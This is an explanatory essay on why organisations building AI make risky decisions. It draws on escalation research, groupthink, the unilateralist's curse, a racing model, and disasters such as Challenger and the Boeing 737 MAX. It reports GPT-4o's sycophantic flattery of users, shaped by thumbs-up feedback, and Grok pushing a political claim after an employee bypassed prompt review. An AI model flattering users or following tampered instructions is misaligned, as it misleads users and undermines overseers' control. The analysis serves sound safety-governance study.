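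*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis that compares the many causes researchers had proposed. A meta-analysis draws on far more evidence than one experiment, but it can overstate an effect if journals prefer positive results. Białek and colleagues knew the published record and still called for larger replications.

There is better evidence for the sunk cost effect, which is closely related to escalation. It occurs when money or effort already spent influences a decision about the future. *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) reports an experiment in which people worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then swap it for a plainly better one. Twenty-three per cent kept the worse ticket. People's general tendency to overvalue what they own explained only about a third of the effect.

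Persisting can also benefit the person who persists. In experiments with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that people rated decision makers who escalated after an earlier investment as more competent, warmer and more confident than those who stopped. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argues that Concorde, the supersonic airliner that the British government privately regarded as a commercial disaster, was a bad deal for the country, but that the politicians and officials involved had their own reasons to carry on at each stage.

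If executives often press on to avoid looking weak, teaching them about sunk costs won't help much. A chief executive who has promised investors a new model may know that it has problems but also that delay would look weak. One remedy is to have someone else decide whether to continue. Kenneth Dunegan tested this idea in a working organisation rather than on students and found support for it under some conditions. In an AI company, the executive who championed an expensive training run would not also decide whether the resulting model was safe to release.

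### Overconfident chief executives

The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate measured chief executives' overconfidence by looking at when they cashed in their stock options. Executives receive much of their pay as options to buy company shares at a fixed price, and their careers also depend on the company. A cautious executive should therefore cash in the options once the share price has risen far enough. Some hold them for years, apparently convinced that the price will keep rising under their leadership.

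In a 2005 study of large American companies, Malmendier and Tate found that investment depended more heavily on how much cash the company had when the chief executive was overconfident. Executives who think the market undervalues their company are reluctant to sell new shares, so they spend freely when they have cash and hold back when they don't. Their 2008 study of takeovers found that the odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher under an overconfident chief executive. The buyer's shares fell by about 0.9% around the announcement in those cases, compared with 0.1% for other buyers.

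Holding options might instead reflect inside knowledge or a taste for risk. Malmendier and Tate found that the executives did not, on average, profit from waiting, which is evidence against inside knowledge. A taste for risk is harder to rule out. David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh used similar measures and found benefits too. They reported in 2012 that companies with overconfident chief executives got more patents, and more widely cited ones, from a given research budget, but only in innovative industries. A board that wants a breakthrough may therefore have good reason to hire an overconfident chief executive.

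The same trait may lead AI executives to underestimate danger, though this is a guess. A bad takeover usually lowers the buyer's share price within days, whereas a chief executive who worries too little about a model's faults may go years without being corrected. There is probably also some selection for confidence among founders, because people who think AI is very dangerous and doubt that they could build it safely are unlikely to start a company to build it.

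### Agreeing too soon

A board or a group of colleagues may fail to restrain an overconfident leader. The psychologist Irving Janis argued in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) that members of close-knit groups can want to agree so much that they stop assessing the alternatives realistically. In his best-known case, the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, President Kennedy's advisers went along with a plan to land about 1,400 Cuban exiles in Cuba, where Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days. One adviser, Arthur Schlesinger, had serious doubts and later reproached himself for staying so quiet in the meetings.

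Janis thought groupthink was most likely when a cohesive group is cut off from outsiders, is under stress and has a leader who makes their preferred answer clear. He compared several American foreign-policy failures with successes such as the Cuban missile crisis, which many of the same people handled much better a year and a half after the Bay of Pigs invasion. But he knew how every case had turned out before he analysed it, which makes it easy to find faults in the discussions that ended badly.

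Later evidence on groupthink is mixed. In a laboratory test published in 1977, Matie Flowers gave teams of students an invented crisis to solve. Teams whose leaders encouraged discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but it made no clear difference whether the members already knew each other. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) analysed historians' accounts of major government decisions and found that poor procedures predicted groupthink, while cohesion and outside threats did not. Roderick Kramer (1998) re-examined the Bay of Pigs decision using newly released records and argued that Kennedy's political calculations explained it better than any desire for harmony.

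Janis's broader theory has therefore not held up well, but his point about leaders has. Staff at AI companies often share a strong sense of mission, which can make them seem prone to groupthink, but breaking up friendships among them would probably achieve little. It would be more useful for the chief executive to speak last and for someone to have the job of presenting the case against a launch.

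### When any one of several can act alone

A group of sensible people can still do something foolish if any one of them can act without the others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

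Suppose five AI companies have similar models, and any of them could publish its model for anyone to download, a step that nobody can reverse. Publication would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1 on some scale. Each company wants what is best for the world, but its estimate of that value is −1 plus a random error. The errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

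A company publishes if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error greater than 1. In a normal distribution, about 16% of errors are that large, so a company deciding alone would wrongly publish about 16% of the time. The probability that all five hold back is 0.84^5, or 0.42, so the chance that at least one publishes is 58%. That chance rises to 82% with ten companies and 97% with twenty. In general, if *N* actors each make the mistake with probability *p*, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

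In this example, the most optimistic company decides for everybody, which causes trouble even though no company is selfish or biased. A larger group is likely to contain a more extreme optimist. Auctions have the same structure. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, since nobody else thought the item was worth that price.

The calculation assumes that the companies' errors are independent, but AI companies read the same research, hire each other's staff and run similar tests, so they will often be wrong together. Shared errors weaken the curse, because five companies with the same blind spots behave more like one, but they also make voting, the most obvious remedy, less effective. The table shows the chance of a harmful publication in the same example.

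| Errors among the five companies | Any one can publish | Three must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58% | 3% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between each pair | 41% | 11% |
| Identical | 16% | 16% |

A vote almost eliminates the mistake if the judges are independent, but changes nothing if they always think alike. Shared optimism is worse still, because if everyone's estimates run too high, even a single actor is likely to go wrong, as Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) noted in an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*. If optimism added 1 to every estimate in the example, each company would publish half the time, and at least one of five companies with independent errors would publish 97% of the time.

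People who recognise the curse can also correct for it without talking to each other. Before acting, each can ask what it would mean if everyone else had considered the same question and decided not to act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under certain assumptions about how often such actions are good or bad, each of four actors should proceed only if its estimate is above 1 rather than above zero. In the example, this would cut the chance that any of the four companies makes a harmful publication from about 50% to 9%. The online post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* therefore objects to treating the curse as a flaw in collective action that affects every kind of agent. The curse affects people who take their own estimate at face value, though that is probably most people most of the time.

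The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes a more basic objection, that people who act alone have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues, who discuss this case themselves, reply that people may remember the successes of lone rebels better than the failures, and that a fair vote on Ellsberg's leak might have included the public as well as officials with security clearances. They also accept that if a society already discourages independent action too strongly, the curse may bring the amount of it closer to the right level.

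The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If a release would do good, with a true value of +1, and any one of five people could block it, at least one would wrongly block it 58% of the time. So giving every safety tester a veto would prevent some disasters but also block many useful products. Requiring several people to agree before either a risky release or a permanent cancellation avoids both problems, as long as those people don't all get their information from the same place.

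### Racing

The companies in the last example ignored each other. In a race, each company also has to worry about what happens if a rival finishes first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

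Suppose first that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. All *n* teams choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But if the team would have won anyway, the reduction only makes its own AI more dangerous, which gives an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

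Adding teams makes the race less safe here because each team is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by skipping precautions. Greater enmity between teams also makes the race less safe. A high *μ* makes it safer because differences in skill then matter more than any advantage gained by skipping precautions.

Information can make things worse. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with *μ* at 2 and *e* at 1.

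| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety, since it would otherwise probably lose. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. The leader has to cut its precautions until the team in second place no longer finds competing worthwhile, and it has to cut more when its lead is smaller. With *e* at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

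There are exceptions. Adding teams lowers the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak, reckless team is less likely to win against more rivals. And when skill matters little and enmity between teams is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

The most capable team wins in all three versions, as it would have done if every team had been perfectly safe. The teams give up safety to gain an advantage that their rivals' cuts then cancel out. This is why proposals for companies to slow down together are appealing in theory. The teams need not be greedy to behave this way. A team can have high enmity on principle, for example because its members sincerely believe that a rival would use powerful AI to oppress people, and in the model this enmity makes the team less careful.

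The model is very simple, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. They give every team the same enmity towards every other, treat knowledge of capabilities as either perfect or absent, and calculate the equilibrium without modelling how the race develops over time. They also don't test the model against data, so the percentages are illustrations rather than forecasts.

A participant in an online discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, objected that developers need their systems to be safe in at least some respects to work in the real world. The model leaves this out because it treats all safety as lost speed. The objection is a good one for faults that customers notice, such as a coding tool that deletes files, but weaker for faults that stay hidden until after the race, which would matter most. Someone also suggested adding a government regulator, who could punish a team for cutting safety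 and so change the equilibrium.

It is also unclear how closely the real industry resembles a race with a single winner. Several companies now sell models of broadly similar ability, and one that falls behind for a few months can recover, which should reduce the pressure. On the other hand, companies now know much more about how close their rivals are, because they publish test scores with almost every new model. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capability, since nobody knew how hard the problem was.

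### The flattering chatbot

Two decisions from 2025 show how well these explanations fit real cases. The main evidence in both cases is the company's own account, written after public embarrassment.

The first is OpenAI's launch of the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite some expert testers' unease. OpenAI said these testers were mostly worried about the model's tone and style, and that none had identified flattery as the problem. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over the experts.

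The case best illustrates the point about correlated errors. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks helped to train the model, and the same kind of clicks helped to judge it in trials with users. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a model that learns to flatter will also do well in the trial. The trial was therefore a poor check for flattery, and the testers' opinion was more independent. OpenAI acknowledges that the trials lacked the right signals to detect the problem, but the link to the clicks used in training is an inference.

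The other explanations fit less well. Groupthink usually involves people who keep their doubts to themselves, and these testers spoke up. OpenAI may have been somewhat overconfident, since it expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and so didn't announce it in advance, even though its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. The company had also released five major updates to the model in about a year, which could have made launches feel routine and led staff towards normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs, but nothing in OpenAI's account confirms this. The account doesn't mention a competitor either, so blaming the race between companies is plausible but speculative.

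### The changes to Grok

The second case involves Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions on the social network X. Like other chatbots, it works from a system prompt, a set of instructions from the company that applies to every conversation. In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things.

According to xAI's statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk’s xAI tries to explain Grok’s South African race relations freakout*, someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic. Whoever made the change bypassed xAI's process for reviewing such changes. The company reversed the change and said that it would publish Grok's prompts from then on. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’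 Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI also promised further checks on employees' ability to alter the prompts.

This has the structure of the unilateralist's curse. If any one of many employees can change the instructions, the company's behaviour depends on whichever of them is most convinced that a change is a good idea. A rule that a second person must approve each change would help a great deal if enforced. In the earlier example with five independent judges, requiring any two to agree cuts the chance of a harmful action from 58% to 18%. But the curse concerns people who mean well, and xAI did not name the person responsible or explain the motive, which might have been a sincere wish to correct perceived bias or an intent to sabotage. Outsiders also have only the company's word that the change was unauthorised.

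The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok’s prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, so the company knew three months before the May incident that its controls could fail. An individual's rash act may explain the February incident, but by May the weak controls were also a governance failure.

Grok's instructions were changed again in July, this time by xAI as a company and not by a rogue employee. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the new instructions told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. The checks that xAI had promised in May could stop an employee from acting alone, but they could not stop the people in charge from changing the instructions themselves.

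## What do disasters in other industries show about fragile organisations?

Requiring a second person to approve each change can stop one rash employee, but it helps much less when everyone who reviews the change approves it in good faith and is wrong. Such mistakes have happened repeatedly in nuclear power, spaceflight and aviation, which have far more experience of danger than AI companies do. Researchers have argued for more than forty years about why.

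### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed, so no water got through. A yellow maintenance tag hid a light that would have revealed this, according to *Organizational Risks*, a chapter of the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to release it, then stuck open. The operators thought the valve had shut because a light on the control panel went off, but this meant only that the plant had sent the valve a signal to shut.

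Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Meanwhile, another instrument made the system look too full, because steam was pushing up the water level at the point it measured. The operators had learned in training to fear overfilling, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were keeping the core covered. About half the core melted, but little radiation escaped and nobody died.

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984) from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that some systems combine two dangerous properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand. Tight coupling means that steps follow each other quickly, with little slack and no easy way to pause. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since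 a muddle in one department rarely spreads before someone notices. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought that small failures in such a system would sooner or later combine into a serious accident, however good its managers were. By "normal" he meant that these accidents follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

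Adding safety devices doesn't necessarily help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow also thought such systems needed two conflicting kinds of management: strict central control, because tight coupling leaves no time for debate, and improvisation by people on the spot, because no rulebook covers every combination of faults in a complex system. He doubted that any organisation could do both, and concluded that society should give up nuclear power. Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar conclusion about superintelligent AI, though for different reasons.

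But people could have foreseen the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency pumps. That reactor was running at low power and came to no harm. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged his colleagues to warn its customers, but eighteen months later the warning still hadn't gone out. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, add that operators at Three Mile Island had got used to handling small faults informally, without reporting them. Perrow's theory doesn't explain why nobody had told the operators what to look for, though it explains their confusion that morning well.

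### Organisations that seldom fail

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's pessimism. The researchers used the term "high-reliability organisations" for those that run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. Their examples were air traffic control, a nuclear power station and the US Navy's aircraft carriers.

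A carrier's crew lands jets on a short, moving deck, sometimes at night, close to fuel and bombs. Many of the sailors are very young, and the crew changes constantly. The researchers found that officers gave orders by rank in quiet periods, but that during intense flying, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. The same crew could work under central control and improvise when necessary, which was a practical answer to Perrow's dilemma. Crews also trained constantly, checked each other's work and won praise for reporting their own mistakes.

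Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later summarised these findings as five habits. People in such organisations think constantly about what could fail, distrust simple explanations, watch front-line work closely, prepare to recover from surprises and, in a crisis, let those with the most expertise decide, whatever their rank. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) adds that these organisations value maintenance as much as novelty and investigate failures mainly to improve the system, not to find someone to blame.

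The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records and did not compare them with similar organisations that failed, so it is hard to know which habits mattered. Aircraft carriers also had generous budgets, familiar equipment and no commercial competitors. Their crews had learned from terrible accidents, including a 1967 fire on the USS *Forrestal* that killed 134 people.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long list of close calls in the archives, even though this case should have suited the optimists. The armed forces had money, discipline and every reason to be careful, and no weapon had ever gone off by accident. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised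 the alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The planes were already moving when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

In another case, a safety measure created the danger. In January 1968, a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, an American base in Greenland. The Air Force had been flying bombers over Thule to watch its missile-warning radar, in case a Soviet attack cut the radar's communications. If one of the bombs had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment, as they expected to happen in a Soviet attack. Sagan also found that officers often played down incidents to protect their reputations, which made it harder for others to learn from those incidents. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better.

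The optimists can reply that there was still no accidental explosion or war. A close call may mean that a system nearly failed or that its last defence worked, as the officer's car did at Volk Field. La Porte protested that his group had never claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident. Sagan did show that a long record without disaster can depend on a great deal of unnoticed luck.

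### The Challenger launch

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows in unusual detail how an organisation can come to rely on luck. The shuttle's booster rockets came in steel segments, and two rubber O-rings, the second a backup, sealed each joint. The designers did not expect hot gas to reach either ring.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem with the booster joint back to 1977, when a test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure instead of closing. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA responsible for the boosters, objected strongly to the design. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eaten 0.053 inches into one of the main sealing rings, but NASA kept flying. A year later, Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work once pressure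 had built up, and officials then waived NASA's rule requiring a working backup.

Damage to the boosters' sealing rings became common in 1984. Engineers calculated that gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, so they judged the damage acceptable. On a flight in April 1985, gas burned through a main ring in the booster's nozzle and damaged the backup ring too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a formal block on further launches and then waived it six times in a row. His superiors didn't know about the block or the waivers.

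In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, warned in a memo that the same failure in a joint between segments could cause "loss of human life". That December, the company asked NASA to mark the problem as closed, although its own engineers were still looking for a solution. One of Thiokol's managers told the commission that he had recommended this "because I was asked to do it".

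On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted about 26°F (−3°C) for the next morning's launch. The coldest earlier launch was at 53°F, and on that flight soot "black just like coal" had blown past a main ring. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would not spring into the gap quickly enough to seal it. The commission reconstructed what happened next almost hour by hour.

At about 8:45 that evening, the engineers presented their case to NASA by telephone, and Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature rule the night before a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. Someone pointed out that soot had also blown past a ring on a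 flight at 75°F. When NASA's staff asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they realised that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers, and at about 11 p.m. they told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. A NASA manager asked if anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

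Half an hour later, Mulloy phoned the shuttle programme's manager about rough seas where ships were due to recover the boosters. He did not mention the O-rings, because he thought his own level of management had settled the matter. The launch director did not know about Thiokol's objection either, and said afterwards that he would have stopped the launch if he had known. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

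Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that the boosters were ready. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and nobody could. Once the burden of proof had moved, the engineers' uncertainty wrongly became a reason to launch.

### What the numbers could have shown

The link between cold and damage is much clearer when the undamaged flights are included. The commission's records cover 23 earlier flights whose boosters came back for inspection. Hot gas had reached a ring between booster segments on all four launches below 65°F, but on only three of the nineteen warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest launches would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 250 times. The discussion compared damaged flights only with each other, so the one at 75°F seemed to undermine the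 engineers' case. A University of Waterloo teaching text uses the episode to illustrate the danger of judging a trend from part of the data.

The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989) used the same 23 flights to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in these joints. They put it at 13% or more at 31°F, the temperature of the joints at launch, compared with about 2% at 60°F. The first figure is uncertain because it extends a trend 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. But if it is roughly right, *Challenger*'s launch was still more likely to succeed than fail, and success would have given NASA its twenty-fifth in a row and a precedent for launching in freezing weather.

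In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at around 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought great care might bring this slightly below 1 in 100.

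The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions and lost two. The chance of losing at least two is about 39% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and less than one in a million if it is 1 in 100,000.

Twenty-four safe flights could not have justified the managers' confidence. A vehicle that fails on average once in 100 flights has a 79% chance of completing 24 without a failure, and even one that fails once in 25 has a 38% chance. Officials also claimed a "safety factor" of three, because gas had eroded the O-rings to only a third of the depth at which one failed in tests. Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

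### How warnings become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called the pattern the normalisation of deviance. People accept a small departure from a standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the standard for judging the next one. At first, no damage to the O-rings was acceptable. Later, damage was acceptable if it was no worse than before, and eventually engineers had a formula for how much to expect. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* lists production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture as the forces Vaughan held responsible.

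Vaughan found that the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe and had mostly followed the rules, whereas a simpler account holds that they knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. If Vaughan is right, stricter punishment for breaking rules would not have saved the crew. The commission was harsher, concluding that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to please a major customer. Its view has dominated discussion ever since, as NASA's own history of Marshall, *Power to Explore*, observes. Vaughan's explanation is most convincing for the early years, when each decision looked reasonable, and less so for the last six months, because by then Boisjoly had put the danger in writing.

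Seventeen years after *Challenger*, NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*. A piece of insulating foam fell from the fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and damaged the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its way home on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a very similar history. The shuttle's designers had not expected foam to hit it, but foam from the same part of the tank had come off on about 10% of the flights with usable pictures. NASA began to call such strikes "in-family", meaning within its experience. After a large piece struck a booster in October 2002, managers gave that strike a lower status than earlier ones and postponed the deadline for dealing with the problem until after *Columbia*'s flight.

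While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers wanted photographs of the wing, but managers again shifted the burden of proof, expecting the engineers to show first that there was a serious danger. NASA was also under schedule pressure again, this time to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 2004.

NASA set up a new safety office after the *Challenger* disaster, but many of the agency's safety staff still depended on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. In 1999, an outside team warned that NASA was using past success to justify taking more risk. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in 2003 that both problems remained. In one respect the situation had got worse, because engineers had written increasingly worried memos before *Challenger*, but the board found nothing similar about the foam that struck *Columbia*.

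The board also criticised Feynman's comparison of the shuttle flights to Russian roulette. A player knows that the next shot may be fatal, whereas NASA's staff looked at incidents one at a time and saw each as a maintenance problem. Vaughan draws some hope from how slowly both disasters developed, since a long build-up gives people many chances to step in.

### Commercial pressure and a weak regulator

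An organisation can be under severe pressure without having a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues use *Challenger* and Chernobyl as evidence that organisations fail even without competition, but both disasters involved other kinds of pressure. NASA had promised politicians frequent, cheap flights. Kroll and colleagues recount that a safety test at Chernobyl was postponed until night because factories needed the plant's electricity to meet their end-of-quarter quotas, which left an unprepared shift to run it.

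When Boeing's rival Airbus announced a more efficient version of its A320, Boeing fitted larger engines to its existing 737 because designing a new plane would have taken longer. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down in certain steep climbs. During development, Boeing gave MCAS much more power over the tail and let it act on a single sensor's reading. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings led MCAS to force two 737 MAX planes into dives, and 346 people died.

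Boeing wanted regulators to treat the MAX as a variant of the old 737, so that airlines could avoid expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a million dollars per plane if pilots needed that training. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, let Boeing employees do much of the safety analysis on its behalf, and a congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled some of their engineers. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX might have about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

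Normalised deviance explains only part of the MAX case, which Barkett and colleagues treat as another example of it. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. By contrast, nobody at Thiokol hid the O-ring damage from Marshall. A company whose staff withhold facts from a regulator needs a different remedy from one whose staff have stopped noticing the danger, because listening more won't help a regulator that can't check what it is told.

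### Submarines that stopped sinking

The US Navy's submarine service greatly improved a poor safety record. From 1915 to 1963, it lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat, or about one every three years. The last of these was the USS *Thresher*, which sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Within months, the Navy created a programme called SUBSAFE, and it has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since.

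The Navy did lose the USS *Scorpion*, which was not SUBSAFE-certified, in 1968, with 99 men aboard. According to Kroll and colleagues, the Navy had dropped safety-critical work from the submarine's overhaul to get it back to sea sooner. Supporters of SUBSAFE often cite *Scorpion* as proof that the programme is needed, but experts still dispute why the submarine sank. SUBSAFE also doesn't explain the whole improvement, because many of the earlier losses involved small, primitive boats. Still, more than sixty years without losing a certified submarine is a remarkable record.

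SUBSAFE is meant only to keep water out of the submarine and make sure it can surface if water gets in. For every part this depends on, the Navy requires physical evidence, such as a test result or a record of the metal used, and inspectors can trace the part to its origin. The manager responsible for cost and schedule can choose only among options that a separate technical authority has approved. Under this arrangement, Mason could not have settled the matter by asking Lund to decide as a manager rather than as an engineer.

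### How much carries over to AI

Barkett and colleagues argue that frontier developers already show the conditions behind these disasters. Competition makes safety work look like delay, safety teams' findings may not reach the people who decide on a launch, and companies write and run the tests that are supposed to restrain them, much as Boeing did. Uneventful releases then pass for evidence of safety. As with the shuttle, two dozen releases without a catastrophe would be weak evidence about whether the risk per release was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The evidence is even weaker if each model is more capable than the last, just as a safe launch at 60°F is weak evidence that a launch at 31°F will be safe.

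Much like Boisjoly, OpenAI's uneasy testers had no number to counter the favourable test results before the GPT-4o launch. Kroll and colleagues describe a related danger at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. When its risk staff found that rising interest rates could badly hurt it, the bank changed the assumptions in its risk model and kept its investments. An AI company could do the same by relaxing a test that its new model fails.

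These resemblances don't prove that AI companies are drifting towards disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases show how organisations fail, not how often. They also acknowledge that AI companies worry about these dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did. That difference is real, but *Columbia* is a reason not to rely on it, because NASA's managers knew the story of *Challenger* well and still repeated its mistakes.

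AI clearly has the first of Perrow's two properties, interactive complexity, since even a model's developers can't fully explain its behaviour. The second, tight coupling, depends on how people use the model. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering chatbot in about a day, which is fairly loose coupling. A large group of AI agents that can run commands on live computer systems is much more tightly coupled, because it can do a lot of damage before anyone reads the logs. A company can therefore loosen the coupling by limiting what its agents can reach or how fast they can act, even if nobody understands the model any better.

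Some habits of high-reliability organisations would be easy to copy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends their preoccupation with failure, together with public audits and exercises in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. But the form of these practices is easier to copy than the substance. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect because colleagues knew that the dissent was only a role. A critic needs real doubts, access to the facts and some power over the decision. Boisjoly had doubts and knew the facts, but he had no power over the decision to launch Challenger.

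*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes a design for more reliable AI software, treats agreement among several AI agents as a form of "deference to expertise". But agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes, so their agreement could be very weak evidence that they are right. Sagan's example of the bomber that monitored the radar at Thule shows a similar problem with backups, since a single accident could have destroyed both the plane and the radar.

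The comparison is weakest where the older industries relied on settled science. Thiokol's engineers could cut an O-ring to a known depth and see whether it held, and the Navy knows what pressure a hull must withstand. AI developers have no agreed way to measure how close a model is to deceiving its users or resisting control. SUBSAFE's methods may therefore suit narrow aims, such as preventing the theft of a model, better than the general aim of making a model safe.

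AI developers also have few serious accidents to learn from. Feynman could check NASA's optimism about the shuttle against nearly 2,900 rocket flights, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. However, developers can test a model thousands of times, which NASA could never do with a shuttle.

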